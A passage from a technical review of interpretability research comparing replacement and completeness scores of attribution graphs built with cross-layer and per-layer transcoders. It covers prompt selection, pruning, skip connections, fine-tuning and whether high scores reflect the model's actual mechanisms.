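| Ameisen and colleagues | March 2025 | 18-layer research model | CLT, 10 million features | 88 | Probably 1 | Unclear | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Ameisen and colleagues | March 2025 | 18-layer research model | PLTs, 10 million features | – | Probably 1 | Unclear | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Lindsey and colleagues | August 2025 | GPT-2 | PLTs with skip connections | – | 260 | No | 0.723 | – |
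| Draye and colleagues | March 2026 | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | CLTs (1.05 million features for Llama) | – | – | – | About 0.8 | About 0.95 |
| Draye and colleagues | March 2026 | GPT-2 | CLT | – | 1 | – | 0.77 | – |
| Birardi and Paulo | June 2026 version | Gemma-2-2B | CLT, 2.5 million features | – | 1 | Subgraph | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* | June 2026 | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | Sparse autoencoders at 4 layers, 32,768 features each | 128 per layer | 300 | No | Chart only | Chart only |
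| Zhuo and colleagues | November 2026 | Qwen3-8B-Base | CLT, 1.18 million features | 360 | 100 | No | 0.617 | 0.902 |

### Single graphs and averages

The scores in the first two rows, 0.61 and 0.37, are almost certainly for one prompt rather than averages. Ameisen and colleagues report them in a table where each row links to a single graph, and just above the table they invite readers to explore representative examples. The graphs are called uspto-telephone, which suggests a passage from a telephone patent. A similar table in the same paper gives the number of nodes in each linked graph, so its scores clearly describe single graphs.

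The paper shows its averages over a dataset of pretraining prompts in a chart. They are consistent with the example, since the biggest improvement came from moving from PLTs to CLTs. But the 0.61 for Anthropic's CLT is the score for that one example, not an average.

It is also unclear whether the authors calculated the 0.61 before or after pruning. They pruned the linked graphs at their default settings, and the scores in their table of pruning thresholds are for pruned graphs. If they also calculated the 0.61 after pruning, the full graphs would score higher.

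Draye and colleagues give one pair of rounded scores for two models, about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness, and don't say how many prompts these summarise. Their one example graph, for GPT-2 completing 'The opposite of "large" is', has a replacement score of 0.77. This is consistent with the reported 0.8, but a single graph for a short, simple prompt can't confirm an average.

Lindsey and colleagues scored unpruned GPT-2 graphs on their 260 curated prompts, and Lin (2025) announced the results that August in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*. One set of PLTs with skip connections, which add a linear path from the MLP's input to its output alongside the sparse features, scored 0.723. The CLT from CLT-Forge scored about 0.08 higher, but the difference could come entirely from the prompts.

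### What larger dictionaries add

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with 300,000 to 10 million features on the 18-layer model. Both scores rose with dictionary size, with "large but diminishing returns". Because the sparsity penalty was fixed, the number of active features per token stayed roughly constant, so the larger dictionaries didn't score higher simply by activating more features. The larger dictionaries were also trained for more steps, so some of the gain may come from longer training.

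Their comparison of CLTs with PLTs holds the number of features fixed, but not the number of parameters. With equal numbers of features spread evenly over the model's 17 MLP layers, the CLT has about five times as many parameters, because each of its features writes to nine layers on average. They also compared the two at equal training compute, where CLTs did better on some measures and about equally well on others. Lindsey and colleagues found that CLTs generally beat PLTs on GPT-2 even with similar numbers of parameters.

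Dictionary size doesn't explain the differences between studies. Draye and colleagues report a score of about 0.8 for Llama-3.2-1B, and describe training a CLT for it with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, or 1.05 million in total. Anthropic's dictionary had almost ten times as many features, but its example graph scored 0.61.

Draye and colleagues also tried to train a CLT to maximise the replacement score directly. The results were unstable and noisy, so they minimised reconstruction error instead.

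### How prompts differ between studies

Zhuo and colleagues follow Anthropic in leaving out easy predictions, but their filter is stricter. They keep a prompt only if the model's most probable next token is correct and the cross-entropy of that prediction is above 0.2. This threshold corresponds to a probability of $e^{-0.2}$, or about 0.82, so it is almost the same as Anthropic's limit of 80% confidence.

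Their other two conditions have no equivalent in Anthropic's filter. The next token must be rare, making up less than one in 10,000 tokens of the pretraining text, and it must not appear earlier in the prompt. The second condition excludes cases where the model could copy the token from the prompt. Copying may be easy to explain, because an attention head can carry the earlier token's embedding to the logit with few features involved, and that path counts as explained in the replacement score. Excluding these cases may therefore lower the average score. Scoring the same dictionary with and without the condition would measure the effect.

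Prompt length can also affect the scores. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* scored 300 conversations between people and chatbots, 100 each with two, four and six turns, where a turn is one message from either side. Both scores rose with length, but the paper shows the values only in a chart.

The paper suggests two possible reasons but tests neither. First, embeddings may have a smaller share of the total influence in longer conversations, which could raise the replacement score only if backward walks also get longer. Second, longer conversations may spread the computation over more features. Extra turns also bring extra error nodes, so this would raise the scores only if the features' share of the influence grew. Because the scores use absolute values, that share could grow without any improvement in the explanation if the additional features partly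 cancel one another.

A limit on the number of features probably isn't responsible. The paper's graphs have at most 128 features per layer for each turn, so a six-turn conversation has at most 3,072 features across the four layers. This is well below circuit-tracer's default limit of 7,500.

A simpler possibility is that the longer conversations differ in other ways. The 100 six-turn conversations aren't extended versions of the two-turn ones, so they may cover different topics or contain more repetition. A better test would score each six-turn conversation after two, four and six turns. If the scores still rose, differences between groups of conversations could not explain the rise, though the content of the added turns might.

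### Similar scores from different graphs

The CLT example from Ameisen and colleagues and the average from Zhuo and colleagues have almost the same replacement score, at 0.61 and 0.617. Their completeness scores are far apart, at 0.80 and 0.902. The relation between the two scores helps explain this:

$$1 - R = N(1 - C)$$

Two graphs can have the same replacement score even if one has shorter backward walks (a smaller $N$) and larger error shares ($1 - C$) than the other.

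For averages over many graphs, dividing $1 - R$ by $1 - C$ does not give the ordinary average of $N$. With bars for averages over graphs $i$, it gives

$$\frac{1-\bar R}{1-\bar C} = \frac{\sum_i N_i\,(1-C_i)}{\sum_i (1-C_i)}$$

This is still an average of the walk lengths, but graphs with low completeness count for more.

| Graphs | MLP layers | Average error share | Implied walk length |
|---|---|---|---|
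| Ameisen and colleagues, CLT | 17 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| Ameisen and colleagues, PLTs | 17 | 0.22 | 2.9 |
| Draye and colleagues | 12 and 16 | About 0.05 | About 4 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | 36 | 0.098 | 3.9 |

The longest possible path has 13 edges in GPT-2 and 37 in Qwen3-8B-Base, but the implied lengths in the table don't increase with depth. Qwen3-8B-Base has about the same implied length as two models with fewer than half as many layers. The gap of nearly 0.2 between the replacement scores reported by Draye and colleagues and those reported by Zhuo and colleagues therefore seems to come from larger error shares in the Qwen graphs.

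Those larger shares could be due to the prompts, the models or the method of calculation. Reconstruction quality doesn't obviously account for them, since Draye and colleagues report that their CLTs explain 70–80% of the variance, and the CLT in Zhuo and colleagues' best row explains 73%.

These walk lengths are rough. If the two figures from Draye and colleagues are rounded to 0.8 and 0.95, the walk length could be from 2.7 to 5.6. They calculate their graphs with the circuit-tracer library. If that library's completeness average includes every node, their figures imply a length of 3 instead of 4, and completeness by Zhuo and colleagues' formula would be about 0.93 instead of 0.95.

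Pruning could also explain why the walks in Anthropic's CLT example are so short. If Anthropic scored the graph after pruning, every walk that reached a pruned feature would end there. Pruning rules also vary. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2026) keeps the edges that account for 95% of the total edge effect, while Ameisen and colleagues keep about 98%.

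Before comparing L0 values, check whether each is a total or a figure per layer, since studies report both. Anthropic's 88 active features per token are a total over 17 layers, or about 5 per layer. Zhuo and colleagues' 360 are a total over 36 layers, or 10 per layer. The conversation study's 128 is a figure per layer, so its total over four layers is 512. Dictionary sizes can be ambiguous in the same way. Zhuo and colleagues describe theirs as having 32,768 features, but this is the number in each layer.

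More active features usually leave less error, but they give a reader more to interpret. A dictionary that scores 0.65 with 400 active features per token isn't clearly better than one that scores 0.60 with 100.

### Graphs that replace different parts of the model

In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, error nodes contain the part of the residual stream that the sparse autoencoders miss at layers 6, 11, 16 and 21, whereas error nodes in the other graphs contain part of an MLP's output. A path through the four layers has at most five edges, compared with up to 37 for Zhuo and colleagues. Each feature node covers a whole turn, which keeps graphs of long conversations manageable. For a 10-turn conversation with 250 tokens, the paper estimates about 5,000 nodes, compared with 128,000 if every token had its own.

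The study's comparison of three dictionaries is still informative because all three used the same conversations and the same kind of graph. One was trained on the average activation over each turn, and another on single tokens. In the third, called nested, some features were trained to reconstruct the turn's average, and the full set was trained to reconstruct single tokens. The nested dictionary scored highest on both measures at every length, followed by the single-token dictionary.

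The paper notes that the nested dictionary scored better despite a slightly higher reconstruction error on single tokens (0.167 compared with 0.162). But those errors appear to come from dictionaries trained at layer 19, and the graphs use separate dictionaries at the other four layers. The nested dictionaries at those layers may not have had higher errors, which would be worth checking.

Some newer graphs also break attention into features, with extra nodes for a sparse replacement of the attention layers. Neuronpedia now offers such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, based on a method from the OpenMOSS group. These graphs' scores would not be comparable with those of ordinary transcoder graphs, where frozen attention is part of the edges and adds no error of its own.

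For example, suppose an attention head carries a token's embedding straight to the logit, and this is the logit's only input. An ordinary graph would have a replacement score of 1. If a sparse replacement for the head's output provided 90% of the logit's input and an error node provided the other 10%, the score would fall to at most 0.9. The lower-scoring graph would explain more of the model, because it would describe what the attention head did.

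Replacement and completeness scores aren't useful for graphs without error nodes, such as Dunefsky and colleagues' original transcoder circuits, because both scores would be 1 even if the transcoder reconstructed the MLPs badly. To get a meaningful score, researchers would have to measure the part of each MLP output that the transcoder misses, add it as a node and calculate its edges to later nodes.

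The Gemma row has a different problem, because its scores are for a subgraph. Before grouping the graph's features, Birardi and Paulo allowed at most 5,000 feature nodes and kept only those that held 95% of the cumulative influence. The resulting 0.53 is therefore weak evidence of how well the CLT works on Gemma.

### Which comparisons are sound

Scores are safest to compare when they come from dictionaries for the same model, tested on the same prompts with the same code. The PLT and CLT graphs from Ameisen and colleagues meet these conditions, although one prompt isn't enough to tell how large the difference usually is. Zhuo and colleagues also used the same 100 prompts for every dictionary they tested.

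Using the same prompts also makes small differences easier to detect, because a prompt that is hard for one dictionary is usually hard for another. Suppose scores for single graphs have a standard deviation of 0.15, and two dictionaries' scores on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.8. The difference between their average scores would have a standard error of about 0.021 if each dictionary were scored on a separate set of 100 prompts, and about 0.009 if both were scored on the same 100. A difference of 0.03 could easily be due to chance with separate prompts, but probably not with shared ones. Studies should therefore report the average per-prompt difference and its standard error, as well as the two averages.

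Even when scores come from the same prompts, the comparison depends on what else the researchers held fixed. Two dictionaries with the same number of features can differ widely in parameters, active features or training steps. Comparing dictionaries at equal L0 (the average number of active features per token) is most relevant to someone who has to read the graphs, while comparing them at equal training compute is more useful to someone deciding what to train.

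Comparisons between models are harder, because some of the score has nothing to do with the dictionary. The baseline score of a transcoder whose decoder weights are all zero, $R_0$, depends only on the model, the prompt and the choice of logits. Researchers could report how much of the remaining gap the dictionary closes:

$$\frac{R - R_0}{1 - R_0}$$

If two models both score 0.6 but have baselines of 0.1 and 0.3, their dictionaries close 56% and 43% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score of 1. Comparing these percentages instead of the raw scores would not correct for differences in depth or L0, but it would avoid crediting a dictionary for influence that never passes through its features.

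Researchers could compare the GPT-2 dictionaries directly, because CLT-Forge already converts its CLTs into circuit-tracer's format. They could score CLT-Forge's GPT-2 dictionary on the 260 prompts from Lindsey and colleagues, without pruning and with the same treatment of the first token. That would show whether the difference between 0.723 and about 0.8 comes from the dictionaries or from how the two groups measured them.

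## Why can better reconstruction fail to raise the score?

Reconstruction error covers every direction of an MLP's output and averages over a large sample of text. The replacement and completeness scores depend only on errors that influence a particular model output on a particular prompt. If a transcoder gets better at reconstructing directions that hardly affect that model output, its reconstruction error can therefore fall without either score improving.

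Suppose an MLP's output at one position is (3, 4), and only the first number affects the logit. The logit has no other inputs, and every feature traces back fully to the prompt.

| Transcoder | Reconstruction | Error | Squared error / squared output | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.5, 4) | (1.5, 0) | 9% | 0.5 |
| B | (3, 2) | (0, 2) | 16% | 1 |

Transcoder A has a smaller error than transcoder B, but A's error supplies half of the logit's input, while B's error has no effect on the logit.

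FVU also squares the error, whereas edge weights are proportional to the error itself. Halving FVU shortens a typical error vector by only 29%, so the scores may improve proportionally less than FVU does, even if the errors keep the same directions.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* offers evidence that some of what real transcoders reconstruct has little effect on a model's predictions. The authors kept only the most active neurons in each MLP of the open model Gemma 3 4B and corrected the MLP's output with a trained linear map. They then measured the KL divergence from the original model, which is zero when both models give the next token the same probabilities and grows as the probabilities differ. The sparsified MLPs matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, although their reconstruction error (FVU) was much higher.

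Some of that advantage may come from training the linear map to reduce KL divergence as well as FVU. But when the authors added further terms to the neurons' reconstruction, FVU fell and KL divergence did not improve. Those terms removed errors that apparently made little difference to the predictions.

### Shorter paths

A dictionary can raise the replacement score by shortening the paths from the prompt to the output, even if it doesn't reduce the error at any step. Shorter paths account for most of the CLT's advantage in the two graphs that Ameisen and colleagues scored for one prompt. The graphs are named uspto-telephone, which matches a simple prompt on their list, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone".

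The CLT graph scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, and the PLT graph scored 0.37 and 0.78. By the relation $1 - R = N(1 - C)$, their average walks have 1.95 and 2.86 edges. The same relation shows how much each difference matters. If the PLT graph kept its error share of 0.22 but had walks as short as the CLT's, its replacement score would be

$$1 - 1.95 \times 0.22 = 0.57$$

If it kept its long walks but had the CLT's error share, its score would be

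$$1 - 2.86 \times 0.20 = 0.43$$

Shorter walks alone would therefore raise the score by 0.20, and smaller error shares alone by 0.06. Completeness depends only on the average error share, so it differs by 0.02 between the two graphs.

The average path lengths of 2.3 edges for a CLT and 3.7 for PLTs come from a different prompt, about capital cities, but they are consistent with the reported replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. If every edge on a path had the average error share, the scores would be about $0.80^{2.3} = 0.60$ for the CLT and $0.78^{3.7} = 0.40$ for the PLTs.

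Average path length, unlike walk length, includes only paths that start at a prompt token. Long paths have more steps where an error can enter, so less of their influence traces back to a token, and they get less weight in the average than they would without errors. This probably affects PLTs more, so the gap between 2.3 for the CLT and 3.7 for PLTs may understate how much a CLT shortens the computation.

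### The Copenhagen chain

The extra length comes from chains like the Copenhagen features in the PLT graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Suppose this chain has seven features, each getting 10% of its input from errors and the rest from the feature before it. Then only $0.9^7$, or 48%, of the last feature's input traces back to the prompt. If a CLT replaces the chain with one feature at layer 1 that also gets 10% of its input from errors, 90% traces back, even though every feature in both graphs has the same non-error share of 0.9.

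A long chain is also more likely to break. If the PLT at one layer has no suitable Copenhagen feature, that layer's contribution goes into an error node, and a reader can't trace it further back. Ameisen and colleagues call this "chain-breaking".

Models may repeat information in this way because the norm of the residual stream grows roughly exponentially from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues saw this growth in their research model, and others had reported it for GPT-2 and several other models. Each layer divides the stream by a measure of its size before reading it, so anything an early layer wrote becomes a smaller part of what later layers read. Later layers have to write it again to keep it readable. A CLT feature can represent all of these repetitions because it writes to many layers, but the shorter path may not match the model's actual computation.

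PLTs could therefore reconstruct each layer as well as a CLT does and still have a much lower replacement score.

### Skip connections

In an August 2025 study, Lindsey and colleagues tested how well reconstruction error predicts the replacement score. They trained many kinds of transcoder on GPT-2, using 100 million tokens of text for each, and scored them on the 260 curated prompts.

They kept the number of parameters roughly equal by making the PLTs wider. GPT-2 has 12 layers, so a set of PLTs needs 12 encoders and 12 decoders. A CLT needs 12 encoders and 78 decoders, because its features also write to later layers. The PLTs had 131,072 features per layer and the CLTs had 32,768, so the PLTs had about 7% more parameters. The CLTs' general lead in replacement score therefore did not come from having more parameters.

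Within each type of transcoder, lower reconstruction error went with a higher replacement score, but transcoders of different types could have the same error and different scores. The clearest case involved skip transcoders, which add a linear skip connection. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) had reported that they offer a better trade-off than sparse autoencoders between interpretable features and damage to the model's predictions.

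On GPT-2, PLTs with skip connections had lower reconstruction error than ordinary PLTs at the same sparsity, but their replacement scores were no better, and were generally worse except when very few features were active. Skip connections had also seemed like a substitute for a CLT that would take less compute, because what a feature writes at one layer passes through the skip connections of later layers, so the feature in effect writes to those layers too.

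Lindsey and colleagues suggest that linear skip connections carry errors forward from earlier layers. Everything these connections get right lowers reconstruction error, including the part that comes from earlier errors, but only the part that traces back through features raises the replacement score.

For example, suppose an MLP contributes 5 units to the logit, and 40% of its input comes from earlier errors. The rest comes from features that trace back fully to the prompt.

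- **With a skip connection:** The linear path reproduces the MLP's output exactly and passes on its inputs in proportion. The logit gets 3 units from features and 2 from the earlier errors, so the replacement score is 0.6.
- **Without one:** A sparse feature supplies 4.5 units and a new error node supplies 0.5. The feature responds to a direction in which earlier errors provide only 10% of the input, so 4.05 of the 5 units trace back to the prompt and the score is 0.81.

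The skip connection removes the new error but lets more of the old errors through.

Skip connections can still raise the replacement score overall. On Llama 3.2 1B, they again gave lower scores at a given reconstruction error, but they reduced the error enough to give higher scores at a given number of active features. This improvement was smaller than the one from CLTs.

Skip connections also helped the incremental CLT, a variant with fewer parameters in which features share the weights that write to each layer. This variant did about as well as PLTs with a similar number of parameters, and adding a skip connection made it do about as well as a full CLT. Lindsey and colleagues had not yet explained this improvement, and carrying errors forward can't fully explain the benefit of skip connections if they help here too.

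### Fine-tuning on the model's predictions

If reconstruction error includes too much that doesn't matter, one remedy is to train transcoders on the model's predictions as well. Lindsey and colleagues tried this with GPT-2 PLTs that had skip connections. They ran the model with all its MLPs replaced and no error terms, and fine-tuned the transcoders to reduce both reconstruction error and KL divergence from the original model.

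| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| FVU | 0.226 | 0.23 |
| Replacement score | 0.723 | 0.705 |

The replacement model's predictions came much closer to the original's, but the replacement score fell slightly, by 0.018. The paper doesn't give a standard error for this fall, but it would be about 0.006 if the standard deviation were 0.15 and the correlation 0.8, as in the earlier example of shared prompts. The fall would then be too large for the choice of prompts to explain, though it comes from a single fine-tuning run.

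The authors suggest that reconstruction error may have needed more weight in training, or that a different end-to-end method might work better. Another possible reason is that KL divergence and the replacement score measure different models. Without error terms, each transcoder receives inputs distorted by earlier errors, and fine-tuning can teach it to compensate. In the local replacement model, the error terms already restore every input, so there is no distortion to compensate for.

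Researchers could test this by fine-tuning only the last layer's transcoder while running the original model up to that layer. There would be no earlier errors to compensate for, so any fall in KL divergence would have to come from a better approximation of the last layer. If the replacement score then rose, compensation would be a likely reason it fell in the original experiment.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* also shows that better predictions can accompany lower replacement scores. With a trained correction, its pruned neurons beat transcoders on KL divergence. But attribution graphs built from neurons had lower replacement scores than graphs built from Gemma Scope, a set of published transcoders for Google's Gemma models, when both had 10 to 100 active units.

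### Sparsity in training and in pruning

Someone who wants a small graph can train a very sparse dictionary, or train a less sparse one and prune the graph afterwards. Lindsey and colleagues compared combinations of the two and found that using both worked better than relying entirely on either. They recommend training with about 5 to 10 times as many active features per token as the final graph should have, so for a graph with 20 features per token, the dictionary would have 100 to 200.

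The difference between reconstruction and influence may explain this advice. Training produces features that reduce error on text in general, before anyone has chosen an output to explain, while pruning happens after that choice. A feature for the end of a quotation may be important for reconstructing an MLP's output but irrelevant to whether the model writes "Austin", so it can be removed from that graph with almost no loss.

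Very heavy pruning eventually removes features that matter. A dictionary with far too many active features is also a problem, because it may spread one step of the computation over many features, some of which pruning would then have to remove.

The best ratio may depend on the scoring rule. Lindsey and colleagues merge pruned features into existing error nodes, which penalizes pruning less than counting them as separate errors would. If they were counted separately, the best ratio could be lower than 5 to 10.

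### More active features

The number of active features can also hide differences in reconstruction quality. Zhuo and colleagues compared four kinds of CLT on Qwen3-8B-Base, all with 32,768 features in each of 36 layers and 3.2 billion tokens of training. The four differ in how they choose which features are active:

- **Per-Layer TopK** keeps the 10 most strongly activated features in every layer.
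- **Cross-Layer TopK** keeps the 360 highest-ranked features across all layers, so some layers can have more than others. The ranking multiplies each feature's activation by the size of what it writes.
- **Cross-Layer BatchTopK** also shares the total among the tokens in a training batch. After training, it uses a fixed threshold for each feature instead.
- **JumpReLU** has learned thresholds and a penalty that pushes the number of active features towards 360.

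Two of these, JumpReLU and BatchTopK, ended up with a different number of active features than intended. JumpReLU's penalty fades as the number of active features nears its target, and the number stalled at 452. BatchTopK's thresholds were too high, which left 289 active features and raised FVU from 26.98% in training to 29.04% in use.

| CLT | Active features per token | FVU | Dead features | Replacement | Completeness |
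|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | – | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |

Dead features are those that did not activate on any of about 8.2 million tokens.

Cross-Layer TopK had the lowest FVU and the highest scores. JumpReLU had by far the worst FVU but came second on both scores. Zhuo and colleagues attribute JumpReLU's high scores to its larger number of active features, which "gives the graph more feature paths to route influence through".

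JumpReLU scored higher than Per-Layer TopK despite much worse reconstruction because its average error share was slightly smaller (0.103 compared with 0.106). Path length does not explain this, since the averages imply walks of 3.8 to 4.0 edges for all four CLTs.

Extra paths alone can't reduce the error share. If two features contribute +2 each to a logit and an error contributes +1, the features' share is 0.8. Replacing the two features with four that contribute +1 each doubles the number of paths but leaves their share at 0.8. The share rises only if the features' contributions grow in absolute size relative to the errors. That could happen because the features capture more of what matters for the output, or because their contributions partly cancel one another, as in the earlier examples with opposite signs.

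The BatchTopK result also fits the explanation poorly. This CLT had 20% fewer active features than Per-Layer TopK and a worse FVU. Both differences should have lowered its replacement score, but the two scores were almost identical, at 0.578 and 0.577.

The order of the lower three could be due to chance. If the standard error is about 0.009, as in the earlier example with 100 shared prompts, JumpReLU's lead of 0.012 over Per-Layer TopK is too small to rely on, but Cross-Layer TopK's lead of 0.040 is large enough. We still need to explain why JumpReLU wasn't clearly worse than the other two of the lower three, given that its FVU was 3 to 5 percentage points higher.

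### Where the active features are

Another possible explanation is how each CLT distributes its active features across layers. Per-Layer TopK is the only one of the four that can't move features to layers where they are more useful. It had the second-best FVU but the lowest replacement score.

Cross-Layer TopK used up to 14.4 active features per token in the middle layers and only 0.9 in the last layer. This lowered FVU in the first 27 layers and raised it in the last nine, so the average fell by only 0.57 percentage points. JumpReLU's feature count varied even more across layers, from 1.4 in one to 28.5 in another, but its FVU was higher than Cross-Layer TopK's in every layer.

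Average FVU gives each of the 36 layers the same weight, but errors in some layers may influence the output more than errors in others. If errors in the middle layers have more influence, moving features there could raise the replacement score by more than the change in average FVU suggests. Zhuo and colleagues could test this with the graphs they have already built, by adding up the influence of the error nodes at each layer.

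### Comparing scores at equal L0

The number of active features matters when comparing scores, because a graph can have a perfect score and still be impossible to read. For example, a graph that uses every neuron of the original MLPs needs no error nodes, so its replacement score is 1, as *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* points out.

The paper therefore compared neurons and transcoders with the same number of active units (L0) on 30 prompts. The Gemma Scope transcoders beat neurons in this comparison, but the TopK transcoders did not. Allowing more active neurons could have reversed the Gemma Scope result.

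For reconstruction, researchers can roughly correct for a difference in L0. Zhuo and colleagues found that FVU for Cross-Layer TopK is proportional to the number of active features raised to the power −0.13. With 452 active features instead of 360, its expected FVU would be

$$27.07\% \times \left(\frac{452}{360}\right)^{-0.13} \approx 26.3\%$$

At equal L0, JumpReLU's FVU would therefore be about 5.9 percentage points worse instead of 5.1. With 289 active features, Cross-Layer TopK would have an expected FVU of about 27.9%, so having fewer active features explains less than half of BatchTopK's disadvantage.

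No such formula exists for the replacement score, but one could be estimated from existing dictionaries. Zhuo and colleagues trained separate Cross-Layer TopK dictionaries with between 180 and 720 active features per token to measure how FVU changes with L0. Scoring these on the same 100 prompts would show how much the replacement score rises with L0 when the method stays the same. If going from 360 to 452 features raised the score by only 0.01, the extra features could not explain why JumpReLU scored about as well as Per-Layer TopK despite its much worse FVU.

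## Does a high score show that the graph describes what the model does?

A high replacement score does not by itself show that the graph describes how the model produced the output. For that, influence in the graph has to match cause and effect in the model, and the features have to correspond to steps the model takes. People also have to understand the features, and the graph has to be able to represent the important step.

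Ameisen and colleagues judge a graph by its interpretability, its sufficiency (whether it accounts for the output) and its mechanistic faithfulness (whether the model uses the mechanisms the graph depicts). The replacement and completeness scores measure only sufficiency, so a high score does not by itself show that the model uses those mechanisms.

### Does influence match the effects of removing features?

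Influence is calculated on the local replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues checked it by intervening in the original model. On 20 prompts, they removed every feature, one at a time, and measured how far the model's predictions moved (their KL divergence from the original predictions). A feature's influence on the logit predicted this effect best, followed by its direct edge to the logit and then the size of its activation.

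They also measured how much removing one feature changed the activations of later features, again on 20 prompts. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the removed feature's influence on the later ones was 0.72. This correlation would be 1 if both measures ranked the pairs of features in the same order, and about 0 if the rankings were unrelated.

Twenty prompts is a small sample, and the interventions covered only chosen layers. For a range of layers, the authors calculated what the MLP outputs would be without the feature, held those outputs fixed, and let the model run normally after that range with its attention patterns frozen. Because these outputs are fixed, removing a feature can't cause further changes within the range. In the second test, the range was the feature's own layer and the next two, a choice the authors call arbitrary.

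The tests are also easier to pass for some pairs of features than for others. A direct edge is the linear effect of one feature's decoder on another's encoder, and the intervention changes that same quantity, so the authors consider confirmation of direct edges "nearly forced". The harder test is whether removing feature A changes feature C through feature B. A separate correlation for pairs with no direct edge would show how well influence predicts these indirect effects.

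The paper's experiments on addition do test such chains. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=" with 95, and the graph has one path for the last digit of the answer and others for its approximate size. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 weakened the whole last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. But when the features for a number ending in 9 were suppressed, the model answered 91, and by the same reasoning the answer should have been 92, with the last digit coming from 6 plus 6.

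The authors often had to push features to negative multiples of their original activations to change an output, because setting them to zero had too little effect. They suspect that their interventions only partly capture the mechanisms. The local replacement model agreed fairly well with the original one layer after a perturbation, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the agreement became much worse over several layers.

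This agreement doesn't rise with the scores. Larger dictionaries had higher replacement scores but, if anything, agreed slightly less with the original model. CLTs scored much higher than PLTs, but both matched the direction of perturbation effects in the original model about equally well.

Even a perfect rank correlation would not make the replacement score accurate as a percentage. Suppose features have a total influence of 0.6 and errors 0.4, but real effects are proportional to the square of influence. The ranking would be right, but the features' true share would be 69%, not 60%. The tests also removed only features, so they did not directly measure the effects of error nodes. Researchers could test an error node by subtracting its error vector from the MLP output in the original model and comparing the effect with the node's influence.

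### A shortcut that raises the score

A replacement score can also rise because the graph is wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, demonstrates how with a toy model whose weights the authors set by hand. The model has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and its output is positive only if $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. It works this out in two steps, one in each MLP layer:

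$$p_1 = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad p_2 = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad p_3 = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad p_4 = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

$$\text{output} = \text{ReLU}(p_1+p_2+p_3+p_4-1)$$

If $a$ and $c$ are +1 and $b$ and $d$ are −1, then $p_1$ and $p_3$ are 1 and the output is 1. If $d$ changes to +1, only $p_1$ is still 1 and the output is 0.

The PLTs and the CLT, trained on all 16 possible inputs, reconstructed the MLP outputs perfectly. The PLTs learned the two steps. The CLT, under enough sparsity pressure, used no second-layer features. Its eight working features were all in the first layer and acted as a lookup table. Four of them each recognised one of the four input combinations with a positive output, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final output. The other four detected matching pairs of inputs and cancelled the corresponding values.

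The CLT's graph therefore has no path from the intermediate values to the output, although the model depends on them. In the example with a positive output, setting $p_1$ to zero makes the model's output fall to 0, whereas the graph implies that it would stay at 1.

Removing features, as Ameisen and colleagues did, would not reveal this mistake. The CLT feature for this input combination wrote $p_1$, $p_3$ and the output. Removing everything it wrote takes away $p_1$ and $p_3$, so the model's output falls to 0, as the graph predicts. The missing step shows up only if we intervene directly on the intermediate values.

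Sparsity penalties favor the shortcut because an active feature can write to additional layers with little or no added penalty. TopK training limits the number of active features, so writing to more layers adds no penalty. Anthropic's penalty does depend on what a feature writes, but it uses the length of all the feature's decoder vectors joined into one. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers has a combined length of $\sqrt{9} = 3$, while nine separate features that each write one of those vectors would have a total of 9. The penalty also levels off for large values, which favors the shortcut further.

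In the toy model, both graphs would have a replacement score of 1 because neither has any error. Real transcoders make errors, and the shortcut graph then scores higher than the other. Suppose errors supply 10% of the input to the output node and to each second-layer feature, while first-layer features get input only from the prompt.

| Graph | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps, as in the model | 0.81 | 0.93 |
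| One step, as in the CLT | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The graph that leaves out a real step does better on both scores, because skipping the step also skips an opportunity for error.

Shortcuts may be less practical in larger problems. With ten pairs of inputs instead of two, a lookup table would need 1,024 features, one for each positive case, while the two-step method would need only 21 neurons. A CLT with a limited number of features might then have to learn the intermediate step.

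### Signs of shortcuts in language models

The authors looked for the same tendency in GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. On GPT-2, they trained a CLT and PLTs with 10,000 features per layer. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the PLTs had similar numbers across layers. For Gemma, they added up each layer's positive contributions to the logit of the most probable token. With PLTs, the contributions came from layers at all depths, but with a CLT, nearly all came from features in the first two layers.

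Both patterns fit the shortcut explanation, but they also fit a harmless one. A CLT is supposed to represent repeated information with one early feature, and the graph attributes all of that feature's output to the layer where it reads. The pattern is also not universal. In the Qwen3-8B-Base CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained with Cross-Layer TopK, the middle layers had the most active features.

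Gemma has memorised the MIT License, a software licence, and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The PLT graph contained features for forms of the word "sell" and features for lists of present-tense verbs. The list features also activated on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists, so they were not specific to the licence. They activated on none of 20 control prompts, and suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling".

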